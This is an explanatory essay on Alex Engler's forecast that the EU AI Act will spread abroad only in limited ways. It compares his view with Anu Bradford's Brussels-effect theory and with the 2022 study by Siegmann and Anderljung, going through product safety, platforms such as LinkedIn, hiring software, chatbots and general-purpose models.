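# Alex Engler's case that the EU AI Act will have a limited Brussels effect

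## What is the Brussels effect, and what did Engler claim about the AI Act?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted a revised version in 2024. In June 2022, while the text was still under negotiation, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He predicted that the Act would change some AI products worldwide, but that Europe alone would not set the international standard for AI, despite the hopes of many EU politicians.

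Besides being a fellow at Brookings, Engler was an associate fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and taught data science at Georgetown University, according to the introductions in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Policy Debate* (2022), the transcript of an online panel the Berlin think tank held that November. He did not oppose the Act, and thought fraud and discrimination were good reasons to pass it. He expected it to matter abroad for AI inside regulated products, for worldwide online platforms and for chatbot notices, but much less for software that developers tailor to one client or place. In a short companion piece, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, he called the expected changes meaningful but "hardly a reshaping of global governance of AI."

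### Bradford's concept

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated the idea in a shorter article, *Exporting Standards* (2014). She also calls it "unilateral regulatory globalization", meaning that one jurisdiction's law comes to govern business in another without the first imposing it or the second willingly adopting it. The EU regulates only its own market, and foreign companies adjust because they want to keep selling there. This requires no treaty, threats or sanctions. Bradford's examples for American readers of products affected by EU rules include make-up, computer software, and the soft-plastic toys that disappeared from McDonald's Happy Meals.

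A company may follow a European rule even in places where nobody requires it. Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who debated Engler on the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung panel, explained why using the example of cars. California has imposed stricter emission limits than other US states. A carmaker that wants to sell there has to change its whole factory, so it might as well sell the cleaner car everywhere, because running a second production line is complicated.

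Bradford names five conditions for this to happen. The market has to be big enough that firms will not abandon it. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and it also needs the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can move to a laxer country. Finally, production has to be "non-divisible", meaning that a firm is better off with one version of its product or conduct than with several. Sometimes the reason is legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete country by country. Sometimes it is technical, because engineers cannot separate the European part of a service from the rest, and often it is economies of scale.

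Bradford says this last condition is the most important one in the theory, and Engler's argument mostly depends on it too. He took the size of the EU's market, 450 million consumers, as given and asked how cheaply a company could keep one AI system for Europe and another for everyone else.

The effect takes two forms. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt laws modelled on or aligned with EU law. The first can lead to the second. Bradford argues that exporters that have paid to meet the EU's strict standards have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same standards, because local competitors that do not export have been following cheaper ones. Engler's Brookings paper adds that multinational companies that have standardised on EU rules strongly oppose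 any new law elsewhere that would conflict with their processes.

Bradford writes that much of global business follows EU rules even though other states frequently don't adopt them into law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published two months after Engler's paper, Charlotte Siegmann and Anderljung write that researchers had shown companies' lobbying leading other governments to adopt EU rules in only one case, an environmental management and auditing scheme. Governments may also copy EU law for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. Bradford points out that EU rules are detailed, exist in many languages and come with offers of technical help, which makes them convenient templates for countries with small administrations.

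### The GDPR as the model case

Engler illustrated both forms with European privacy law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The GDPR and an older EU directive on electronic privacy require websites to ask for consent before they process personal data or set cookies, the small files that track visitors. The de facto effect occurred when many of the world's websites showed every visitor the same consent banner instead of building a separate process for Europeans. Many countries then passed similar privacy laws, partly, Engler argued, because companies did not want conflicting rules.

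On the de facto side, Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered people in the United States both the GDPR's right to erasure (having one's data deleted) and its right to portability (taking a copy of it elsewhere). The figure comes from Jeremy Colvin's *Unchecked Ambiguity and the Globalization of User Privacy Controls Under the GDPR*, a 2019 senior thesis at Princeton University, so it describes the web about a year after the law took effect. It is impressive for a law with no force over an American reading an American website, but about 42% of the sites did not offer Americans both rights. Some of the 58% may also have been preparing for California's own privacy law, which resembles the GDPR and passed in 2018.

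Other evidence is also mixed. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, and multinational clients pressed Australian software firms with no European customers to do the same. But when WhatsApp introduced a compulsory privacy update in January 2021, some of the most criticised parts applied only to users outside Europe, which shows that a company can split its product by region when the gain is worth the trouble.

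On the de jure side, Siegmann and Anderljung report that 13 countries adopted new data privacy laws in 2019 and 2020 and another 13 updated theirs, nearly all under the GDPR's influence. The Cato Institute's *Brussels effect*, a libertarian think tank's review of Bradford's book, says that American technology firms went from worrying about the GDPR's cost to lobbying Congress for a similar law. The theory predicts this lobbying, but by 2022 the US still had no general federal privacy law, although California and Virginia had passed their own.

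The GDPR also gives foreign governments a direct economic reason to copy it, because it lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the Commission judges adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the AI Act proposal contained no similar provision. Still, in 2019 both Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission president, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel had called for a GDPR for AI.

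### What the 2021 proposal would have required

Engler was writing about the Commission's draft, which sorted AI systems by the risk they posed to people's safety and rights. The draft banned a few uses in the highest risk category. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, these were systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups in ways that cause harm, "social scores" that public authorities assign to citizens, and, with some exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places.

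The tier below these, high-risk systems, was the core of the proposal. A system would be high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a machine. It would also be high-risk if its use was on a list that included hiring and managing workers, admitting and grading students, judging creditworthiness, running critical infrastructure, policing and border control. The makers of such systems would have to manage risks, meet standards for training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, build in human oversight, and show that the system was accurate and secure. Before selling a system in the EU, they would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that it met these requirements. They could do the check themselves for most listed uses. Fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 6% for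 breaching the bans or the data rules.

The draft set a lighter duty for chatbots, systems that claim to detect emotions, and deepfakes, which are generated images, sound or video that seem real. People would have to be told that they were dealing with AI. Everything else counted as minimal risk and carried no new duties. According to the official summary of the draft, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), this last group included the vast majority of AI systems, such as spam filters and video games. Siegmann and Anderljung put the high-risk share at 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. So even a complete Brussels effect would have exported demanding rules for only a fairly small part of the industry. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Negotiators added such rules later.

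### The argument for going first

Engler was answering EU politicians who had openly said they wanted to set global standards for AI. When the Commission presented the draft, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms" and that setting the standards would keep it competitive (quoted in European Commission, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, 2021). On 3 May 2022, five weeks before Engler's paper, the European Parliament voted by 495 to 34, with 102 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the EU to act as a global standard-setter and agree on a framework rapidly (summarised in European Parliament, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, 2022). In the report behind the resolution, the committee argued that the EU could gain leverage and "a first-mover advantage" by regulating AI before anyone else (quoted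 in *MEPs back major AI reforms*, a news item by the law firm Pinsent Masons).

Engler's Brookings paper explains the economic reasoning. When the EU passes a regulation, European companies adapt to it first. By the time the rest of the world adopts the European approach, European companies already know how to work under the rules, which gives them a head start over foreign rivals.

Engler replied that European companies get this head start only if EU rules shape markets elsewhere, which he thought "uncertain, if not unlikely". If other countries write different rules or none, a European company's early compliance work gives it no advantage there, and it may have to adapt a second time. He accepted that the Act could have other economic benefits by reducing fraudulent claims and consumer harm. He also noted that private investment in European AI rose from $2 billion in 2020 to nearly $6.5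 billion in 2021, while the public was already debating the draft, but said nobody could know what would have happened without it.

Engler advised the EU to legislate on a timetable that met Europe's own needs. He thought lawmakers should move fast if they saw urgent harms, but should not hurry in order to set a global standard. On the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung panel, he said a rushed law might get wrong the definition of AI, the enforcement system, and the choice of who writes the detailed technical standards. He did not want standards bodies dominated by private companies to decide what counts as acceptable AI in hiring or education. Anderljung expected a stronger Brussels effect than Engler did, but agreed that the EU had time. He said no other jurisdiction was close to passing comparable rules, and the United States would certainly not do so on a similar timescale. Engler's advice therefore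 holds up even if his forecast is wrong, because getting the rules right matters more if they spread.

Engler also wanted the EU to work with other democracies and signal that it was open to their feedback, rather than talk about a race as its politicians had been doing. Otherwise, he warned, the EU might find itself "truly alone at the finish line." Parliament's resolution had also called for closer coordination with like-minded democratic partners, so this was partly a dispute about emphasis. But Parliament had another motive for speed. It feared that others, often undemocratic governments, would write the technical standards if Europe did not. Engler's point about first-mover profits does not address that fear, but he did propose cooperation in response, urging other countries to take part in standard-setting and review their existing rules. He criticised Washington for being slow. A White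 House office had asked US agencies in November 2020 to review their authority over AI, and by his account only the health department had published a thorough answer.

To predict which rules would spread, Engler had to guess how companies would respond to a law that was not yet final, an exercise he called "rife with potential for miscalculation". He thought it worth doing anyway, because general theories about EU influence did not cover how particular provisions would affect particular business models.

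Engler also narrowed the question by setting aside, in a footnote, the EU's normative power (its ability to persuade others by example) to concentrate on changes in law and business incentives. He did expect some of that persuasion. The Brookings summary describes the Act's oversight of government algorithms as inspiration and "a strong template" for other countries. But if a government copied the Act out of admiration, with no pressure from the EU market, this would count as a Brussels effect only under Siegmann and Anderljung's broader definition, not Engler's.

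## Why did Engler expect some AI systems to change worldwide and others not?

The European Commission's draft would have applied to anyone who put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they were based, and to suppliers and users in other countries if the system's output was for use in the EU. An American firm selling hiring software to a German employer would therefore have had to comply. The Act has no force in Ohio, however. Engler thought that what the same firm would sell to an employer there depended on how companies build and sell each kind of system, so he went through the main kinds one at a time.

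### AI inside regulated products

For most products that already needed a safety check under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices, the draft added its AI requirements to the existing conformity assessment. Foreign manufacturers would follow the same procedure as before but have to prove more. In the Brookings paper, Engler explains that the AI system itself would now need documentation, assessment and monitoring, whereas assessors might previously have looked only at how the whole product worked. He thought regulators in some sectors had probably imposed part of this already, but that most of it would be new.

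Engler expected manufacturers to carry these changes over to the products they sold elsewhere, for the same reason Anderljung gave in his carmaker example. Using the example of a conveyor belt, he argued that a second version of a product needs another belt and its own testing and safety procedures, which makes it more expensive. He also expected manufacturers to want matching laws at home once they had adapted.

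The AI in a product is software, which is easier to vary than hardware, so Engler's argument depends a good deal on the cost of testing. The evidence on medical devices supports his argument. Siegmann and Anderljung report that companies tend to offer one device globally and try to make it meet both EU and US requirements. Much of the development cost goes into studies that prove the device safe and effective, and any change that forced a company to repeat those studies would be very expensive.

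So far, this is a clear example of the Brussels effect, as Engler acknowledged. But as he used the term, the EU has to set the rules alone, and he thought three groups would prevent that.

Engler expected exporters already selling in Europe to follow the new rules closely and lobby to avoid losing market share. These included American makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms and Chinese carmakers.

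Engler argued that foreign companies could influence the Act's detailed requirements through the standards bodies. The draft required a high-risk system to be accurate and to allow human oversight, but it did not specify what this meant for an insulin pump or a lift. It left such details largely to the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, which write technical standards for general and electrical products. These two have worked closely for decades with their international counterparts, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engler argued that these ties gave foreign companies a clear way to be heard while Europe wrote its standards. Work on AI standards had also been going on for years, inside and outside the EU, so companies had plenty of time to offer expertise and apply pressure. The Commission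 might get the power to issue technical standards itself, but he doubted that it would use it often, because writing them is so laborious.

Foreign governments were the last group. The EU and the United States had a Trade and Technology Council with a working group on technology standards, and Engler thought a newer EU–India council might take up AI standards too. The United States and China had both begun to treat international standard-setting as a form of technological competition. He concluded that the EU could demand rules for AI in products but would not set them alone.

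Engler used medical devices as his example in the November 2022 debate. The United States creates more medical technology than any other country, and the EU is its biggest export market. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's transcript, Engler attributed the American companies' success to "partially meeting and partially affecting the EU standards." They had recently been through the first update of EU medical device law in 20 years, which he expected to matter more to them than the AI Act. He did not expect many AI rules to suddenly shut such companies out or dramatically change their markets.

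He also conceded that whether to call this a Brussels effect was "a definitional issue", which seems right, because a hospital in Ohio would get the better-documented device either way. Engler's narrower definition leaves out the influence that American firms and officials had on the European standard.

#### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Engler's list of affected sectors needs a correction because it includes aviation and cars. He also named the EU's aviation safety agency as one of the regulators that would check the new AI requirements. But the European Commission's explanatory memorandum says the proposal "would not directly apply" to products under the older style of EU safety law, and gives aviation and cars as examples. Under Article 2, only one article would apply to high-risk systems in these products, and it concerns the Commission's duty to review the law. The EU would have to take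 the AI requirements into account later, when it wrote detailed rules for each sector.

So the 2021 proposal put no direct new duties on makers of cars and aircraft, and any worldwide effect could come only with those later rules. Engler's economic reasoning still holds. Siegmann and Anderljung, who did notice the exception, thought a de facto effect was likely if the requirements ever reached these industries, because the high fixed cost of developing a car or an aircraft encourages companies to make one product for all markets.

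The EU has since treated machinery in a similar way. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the adopted Act, exempts machinery from the Act's direct application. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's machinery regulation. Medical devices stay under the Act, though the Commission can limit duties that overlap with medical device law.

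The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, one of the things that can make AI in a product high-risk. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exclude systems that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience. A Japanese maker of robotic arms still has its production line, so it may well sell arms worldwide that are built to the EU's rules. But those rules will come from machinery law, and the AI Act now applies directly to fewer of the products Engler had in mind.

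### Hiring and other services on a shared platform

Engler's second category was AI in human services, his name for stand-alone software on the draft's high-risk list, such as tools for hiring, education and credit. He thought the spread of the rules would depend on whether a system was part of a platform that connects users across borders.

LinkedIn, the professional networking site owned by Microsoft, was his clearest case. It uses algorithms to place job advertisements and recommend candidates to recruiters, and many of these could be high-risk under the draft Act. The models learn from LinkedIn's users and their interactions with one another. Since a recruiter in Paris may look at candidates in Toronto, the company would have trouble separating a European model from the rest. Any change it made to how it trained, documented or analysed the models to satisfy the EU would therefore affect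 nearly everyone on the site. Engler inferred this from the way the platform works, and he said only that the changes would be "somewhat universal".

The same feature makes conflicting laws a problem. Engler listed what LinkedIn might have to do if another country passed different rules: run separate risk management processes, reduce bias according to different measures, or keep several versions of the same records. The bias rules would probably be the hardest to reconcile. One law might require a recommender to show a job to men and women at equal rates, while another might require it to be equally accurate for both, and a single model often cannot do both. LinkedIn might even have to run the site differently in different countries, which platforms are very reluctant to do.

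Engler therefore expected LinkedIn and Microsoft to resist any foreign law that did not fit the EU's, which would make such laws less likely to pass. That would be both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect.

Microsoft also funds Brookings, Engler's employer. A note under the paper discloses that this funding is general and unrestricted, and says that no donation influenced the findings. The passage on LinkedIn does little to favour Microsoft, since it predicts that the company will lobby against other countries' AI laws.

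Within human services, Engler predicted a Brussels effect with little hedging only for platforms. The AI Act would also add to other EU laws that already applied to the same companies. LinkedIn would fall under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and Microsoft under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology firms. Engler said LinkedIn could become, on paper, the most regulated social media site in the EU.

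### Software built for one employer or place

Much hiring software, by contrast, uses many separate models. Engler described a multinational company that pays an outside developer for AI to analyse CVs and assess candidates. The developer builds different models for different job openings, and perhaps for different regions, if only because applicants write in different languages. In the debate he added that many vendors build a model for each job posting, using the client's data and taking account of local hiring law. Each model would count as a separate AI system under the Act, so the developer would have to bring each one into compliance.

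A vendor that already makes different versions of its product can treat Europe differently at little extra cost. If it builds forty models for a retail chain, ten of them for shops in the EU, the Act covers only those ten. Building all forty the same way has some benefit, but code is much easier to change than a factory line, and nobody will inspect the other thirty.

Engler expected the vendor to follow some of the Act's requirements outside Europe, depending on what each one cost per model. Logging is cheap because once a developer has written code that records how a system performs, it can easily reuse the code in all its models, and the records may be useful to the company anyway. Human oversight and active quality management are expensive because someone has to do the work for every system. Engler thought many companies would decline to provide them outside the EU, and might also take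 less care over collecting and cleaning data, or over testing. On the panel, he imagined a company reasoning that it need not pay for oversight everywhere "because no one's holding our feet to the fire".

If Engler was right, the requirements that spread would mostly be those that protect applicants least. A log can help an investigator find out afterwards why a system rejected someone, but outside the EU there may be no investigator. A person who checks the system's decisions could catch a mistaken rejection at the time.

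Engler's other example was educational software. Such a program may connect a network of students, but schools in different places generally run it independently, so a vendor could again meet the EU's requirements only where it had to.

#### Worker management and ride-hailing

Engler admitted that the line between platforms and local software can easily blur. Software for managing employees is not open to the public as LinkedIn is, but a multinational business may use one system for staff in many countries. If some of those staff work in the EU, the system has to comply there. The vendor might make the whole product compliant so that clients could use it in every office, or it might charge a higher subscription for use in the EU to cover the added cost. Engler did not say which was more likely.

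In the debate, Engler argued that an employer using different algorithms in different countries could not properly compare its staff's productivity scores, which is a practical reason for a single version. His example was a Microsoft product for managing workers, which appears as "VIDA" in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's transcript, apparently meaning Viva. This pressure comes from the customer, so it could produce a Brussels effect even if the vendor could make two versions cheaply.

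Uber was an unclear case for a different reason. The company uses algorithms to match drivers with passengers, set prices and pay, and plan routes, but Engler did not know how far these were global or specific to each city or country. The more global they were, the stronger the Brussels effect would be. Anderljung said much the same on the panel, and he did not know how global they were either.

Even if the Act didn't change Uber's algorithms, it might reveal something about how the company uses AI. The draft required companies to register each stand-alone high-risk system in a public EU database, with a description and its purpose. Engler called the required information "paltry", but thought it might still reveal uses of AI that nobody outside these companies knew about. Regulators could then investigate, and people in other countries could read what they found. He described this as a minor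 worldwide effect.

### Chatbots, bans and government systems

The draft required only that an ordinary chatbot tell users it was AI, though one that advised on eligibility for a loan or a public service might be high-risk and carry all the duties of that category. Engler expected most websites to show the notice to everyone. Adding a line of text costs almost nothing, so a company would be unlikely to build a second chatbot for European visitors or shut them out to avoid it. This differs from the factory case, where manufacturers follow EU rules everywhere because making two versions is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, since showing the notice only to Europeans is also cheap.

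Chatbots in phone apps, such as those Domino's and Starbucks have used, might change only in Europe. Many commercial apps already come in separate national versions because of language or local law. The European version would carry the notice, but the company might feel no pressure to add it to the others. Engler thought that even on websites the notice would be a fairly minor change, though one of the Act's more visible effects abroad.

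Engler discussed the bans only briefly and expected their effects to stay mostly within the EU, probably because several of them restrain public authorities. A police force in Brazil that uses live facial recognition is not selling anything in Europe, so the EU has no market access to withhold from it. The same applies to the high-risk rules for AI in welfare, border control and the courts. Engler thought these rules mattered for Europeans, and pointed out that a faulty algorithm for detecting welfare fraud had led the Dutch government to resign. But he thought they would serve "at most" as inspiration for other countries. This greatly limits the Act's possible reach, because by Siegmann and Anderljung's reading most of the uses on the draft's high-risk list are government uses.

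### Why this implies less spread than the GDPR had

Engler's general rule was that the less a system is built into an international network or platform, the less the Act will change it outside Europe. The rule also fits the other cases if a system counts as "local" when its maker already produces separate versions of it, as with hiring models and national apps. A medical device sold in one version worldwide is not local in this sense.

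Engler's reasoning implies that the AI Act would spread less than the GDPR, though he did not compare the two himself. The GDPR's best-known export is the consent banner, and a website can show the same one to every visitor. The AI Act's nearest equivalent, the chatbot notice, is a small part of the law. The Act's demanding duties apply to each high-risk system individually, and many of those systems are local regardless of regulation. The GDPR also covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, while the high-risk rules would cover only a small share of AI.

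This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a banner is one of the cheapest GDPR requirements to meet. The more expensive requirements, such as deleting a person's data on request, are more comparable to the AI Act's high-risk duties, and they also spread unevenly.

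## Where do Siegmann and Anderljung disagree with Engler?

In August 2022, two months after Engler's paper, Charlotte Siegmann, an economics fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Markus Anderljung published a much longer study of the same draft law. They tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They also expected the EU to have more influence on AI rules abroad than the United States or China. They had read Engler's paper, though, and accepted much of its reasoning about companies.

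### The company's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung reworked Bradford's conditions into five factors. The first is the market, which has to be large and served by companies that also sell elsewhere. They estimate that the EU has at least 15% of the world AI market, but size alone is not enough. EU chemical rules spread widely through multinational firms, while rules for the metal industry did not, because metal companies mostly sell within one region.

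EU rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or there is nothing to export. Regulators must be able to write workable rules and enforce them, and Siegmann and Anderljung had some doubts about this. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible, and the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra staff for enforcement.

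Demand has to be fairly inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. A study for the Commission estimated the cost of compliance at up to 17% of the cost of developing a high-risk system. Europeans can't easily avoid this cost by buying abroad, since the Act covers imports, but a customer in Canada can choose a cheaper product that doesn't comply.

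The last factor is the cost of differentiation, which means selling one version in the EU and another elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare this with the cost of selling the EU version everywhere. Suppose a company has decided to stay in the EU and has built a version that complies. It will also sell that version abroad if:

*revenue abroad from the EU version − the running cost of complying there*

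is greater than

*revenue abroad from a separate version − that version's own compliance costs − the cost of maintaining two products.*

The cost of developing the compliant version doesn't affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it. An expensive requirement can therefore spread beyond Europe if the company pays for it only once, while a cheaper one may stay in Europe if it adds a cost for every customer or system.

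The following invented numbers compare a platform with a vendor of hiring software, on the assumption that no law outside the EU imposes compliance costs on the separate version.

| | Platform | Hiring vendor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue abroad from either version | 100 | 100 |
| Running cost of EU compliance abroad | 5 | 15 |
| Cost of maintaining two versions | 20 | 2 |
| **Left over with the EU version** | **95** | **85** |
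| **Left over with a separate version** | **80** | **98** |

The platform complies everywhere because a second version would cost more than compliance. The vendor follows the EU's rules only in the EU, because it already builds many models and leaving some non-compliant costs it very little.

Changes in revenue can reverse both results. If employers abroad saw EU compliance as a sign of quality and paid the vendor 14 more for it, the EU version would leave the vendor with 99, and the vendor would sell it everywhere. This is plausible because buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules, as a sign of quality. But if compliance made the platform's recommendations worse and reduced its revenue by 16, the platform would be left with 79 and would do better with two versions.

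The calculation also assumes that a product that satisfies EU law satisfies every other country's law. If another country adopts conflicting rules, the company has to make a second version anyway, and the EU version loses much of its advantage.

### Early forking

The cost of maintaining two versions depends largely on how early in development the company has to separate them. A developer typically designs a system, collects data, trains a model, perhaps trains it further for a particular task (fine-tuning), tests it and adds an interface. A change near the end is easy to confine to Europe. Tesla, for example, restricted its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

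If the law requires different training data, the developer may have to collect that data, train a second model, and test and maintain both. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking. The developer also loses some economies of scale, since training one model for everybody spreads the cost over all users and lets the developer learn from all their data.

Engler argued that code is much easier to vary than a factory line. Siegmann and Anderljung disagree when a company has to split its product early in development, which they call early forking, because training a second model can be as wasteful as building a second production line.

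The draft's data rules might have helped or hurt the Act's spread. They required representative data, which can mean changes at the start of development, but they also required developers to consider where people would use the system. If regulators took this to mean training only on European data, companies would have to build a European model and would have little reason to sell it in Brazil. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's November 2022 debate, Anderljung warned that the EU could strongly undermine its worldwide influence this way.

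### Platforms and chatbots

Siegmann and Anderljung accept Engler's argument about LinkedIn for requirements that would change the underlying system, and they think many requirements would. But they say LinkedIn could meet some other requirements in Europe alone. For instance, it could hire people to oversee recommendations shown to European recruiters, or filter those recommendations after a shared model has produced them. Fine-tuning might also be enough for some requirements.

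This correction is useful because a model that learns from users worldwide can still have a layer that applies only in Europe. Which parts of the Act affect a user in Toronto would then depend on whether LinkedIn's engineers make each change in the shared model or in the European layer. Siegmann and Anderljung still think a de facto effect is likely on international platforms, so they differ from Engler mainly on how complete it would be.

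Siegmann and Anderljung are less sure about other software for hiring and managing workers. Bad publicity, such as the news that Amazon's CV-screening tool favoured men, may push companies towards stricter standards. But the traits of a successful employee may differ between regions, which would give developers a reason to train separate models anyway. Engler makes a similar argument about hiring vendors.

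On chatbots, it is Engler who expects more of a Brussels effect, since he predicts in his Brookings paper that most websites will show the AI notice to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung reply that a website can also recognise European visitors by their internet addresses and show the notice only to them. Both costs in the inequality are then close to zero, so the choice depends on revenue. A company will show the notice worldwide if customers trust it more for doing so, or if they would resent a double standard, but not if customers like the chatbot less once they know it is an AI.

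Siegmann and Anderljung are not entirely consistent about how likely the transparency rules are to have a de facto effect. They predict only a "very weak" effect in their introduction, but call one "likely for some" in the table that summarises their conclusions. They add in the table that its strength depends on whether customers see disclosure as a sign of quality, so the two passages differ mostly in tone.

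Siegmann and Anderljung looked for evidence in California, which passed a law in 2018 requiring large websites to disclose certain bots to Californians, but nobody had published an evaluation of whether companies extended the notices to other places. The Californian law also makes Engler's prediction harder to test, because an American website that discloses its chatbot to everyone may be complying with that law rather than the EU's.

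### Who will pay for risk management?

The two forecasts differ most clearly on risk management. Engler thought hiring companies might skip it where nobody would check. Siegmann and Anderljung think companies will often use one risk management system worldwide, because many already have risk departments and most of the cost may be fixed.

Siegmann and Anderljung cite the study for the Commission, which estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. At those rates, total maintenance spending exceeds the setup cost within three to five years. Their argument therefore depends on maintenance costing about the same when a company extends the system to products outside Europe. It may well cost more, because they say elsewhere in the report that companies would probably need extra staff to extend risk management, human oversight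 and monitoring after sale to the rest of the world.

Which forecast is better probably depends on how many systems a company has. A company can write one procedure for finding and handling risks and use it in every office, but somebody still has to apply it to each model. That is a modest job for a manufacturer with one diagnostic device, so Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast seems better there. Engler's forecast seems better for his hiring vendor, which may have to apply the procedure to dozens of models.

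European risk management could also have an indirect effect abroad. If a company found through its checks in Europe that its hiring model unfairly rejects older applicants, it would have trouble telling an American court that it had no reason to suspect the same fault in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung think such pressure could lead companies to fix problems worldwide. More speculatively, they suggest that some might instead keep their European products and risk teams separate so that faults found there would not apply elsewhere.

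Siegmann and Anderljung disagree less with Engler about the other duties. All three expect record-keeping to spread fairly easily and recognise that human oversight costs more as a company extends it. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect worldwide improvements in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity where the work goes into a shared model. Engler was more pessimistic about testing, but he was thinking of vendors that build separate models.

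### General-purpose models

Engler's paper does not cover general-purpose models. By May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, had proposed adding rules for these models to the draft Act. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was plausible for some large companies' models if a similar text became law.

They thought the original draft could also affect such models. A company that wanted to use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise job applicants' answers would need information about how OpenAI had trained it, and might demand in its contract that the model meet some EU requirements. The developer might comply to improve its reputation, or because it wanted to sell a high-risk product itself. GPT-3 is thought to have cost about $4.6 million to train, so a developer would be reluctant to train a second model for Europe.

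This is the most serious challenge to Engler's rule that local software escapes the Act's influence. If a vendor builds forty hiring models by fine-tuning one general-purpose model, a change to the general-purpose model reaches all forty, including those for shops in Ohio. The same could happen in credit scoring or other industries where companies mostly operate in one country.

But the developer may not need to change the shared model. Siegmann and Anderljung say it was still unclear how far fine-tuning and filtering could satisfy the requirements. Developers could also refuse high-risk customers. For example, OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited using GPT-3 to help decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

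By November 2022, Engler had a view on regulating these models, and he and Anderljung argued about it in the debate. Engler called the member states' latest proposal "deeply confused", saying it lacked a real definition of general-purpose AI and abandoned regulating by risk. He wanted the company that uses a model for a high-risk purpose to bear most of the responsibility, and the developer to give that company the necessary information. He also opposed regulating the release of open-source models, because he thought such releases helped science and limited corporate power.

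Anderljung thought the proposal was moving in the right direction. Many products may depend on one model, so poor cybersecurity at its developer could harm them all. He agreed, though, that "general purpose" was probably the wrong target, and that companies further down the chain needed better information. His argument was about what the law should require, and it does not settle whether the requirements would spread.

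### How EU rules might reach other governments

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for a de jure effect, and think the most important is simple copying. A government may adopt EU rules because they seem to solve a problem it also has. The lawmaker responsible for an AI bill in Brazil's lower house said that the EU's efforts were the bill's main inspiration. Siegmann and Anderljung expect other countries to borrow the duties for high-risk systems more readily than the Act's overall structure. In the debate, Anderljung said that countries such as Britain and Canada would want to do something slightly different from the EU, and could choose which systems to regulate. That would cause companies less trouble than inconsistent requirements on the same systems.

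The EU can also promote its rules through international negotiations and standards bodies. Engler argues that the close ties between European and international standards bodies would let foreigners influence the EU's rules. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the same ties as a reason to expect the EU to influence international standards. Influence can go both ways because the people in these bodies negotiate with one another. The EU has traditionally been strong in these bodies, though growing American and Chinese involvement might weaken its position.

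A third channel is the corporate lobbying that Bradford described. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that if California passed a law like the EU's, companies might first oppose it and then ask Congress for a national version. They considered the remaining channel, conditionality, implausible for the AI Act. Conditionality means rewarding countries that have equivalent laws, as the GDPR does by allowing data to flow freely to them.

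Siegmann and Anderljung warned that similar laws do not prove EU influence. Two governments may respond to the same problem in the same way, so a researcher has to trace how one law affected the other. They were also cautious about predicting that the largest countries would copy the EU. China had often copied EU rules, but it was already writing its own for AI and would not restrict state surveillance. The United States had rarely copied EU rules.

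### How much is a matter of definition?

Siegmann and Anderljung agree with Engler that rules for products such as medical devices will probably spread, and that most rules for government systems will not. They also expect most of the Act's bans to have little effect on companies abroad. Their main exception is the ban on manipulation, which might force social media companies to redesign their recommendation algorithms if regulators interpret it broadly. Neither Engler nor Anderljung wanted the EU to rush the law.

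Early in that discussion, Anderljung wondered whether he and Engler agreed about everything and "just disagree about how to summarize our views". Much of their disagreement is indeed about what to call a Brussels effect. Engler counts only rules that the EU sets alone through the pull of its market, while Siegmann and Anderljung count any spread of EU regulation. *EU AI Act*, an article from the privacy-law publisher Privacy Laws & Business, quotes Bradford describing the effect as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets", which is close to Engler's usage. But the article also notes that people regard foreign legislatures' copying of the GDPR as one of the effect's most significant forms, so Siegmann and Anderljung's broader meaning is common too.

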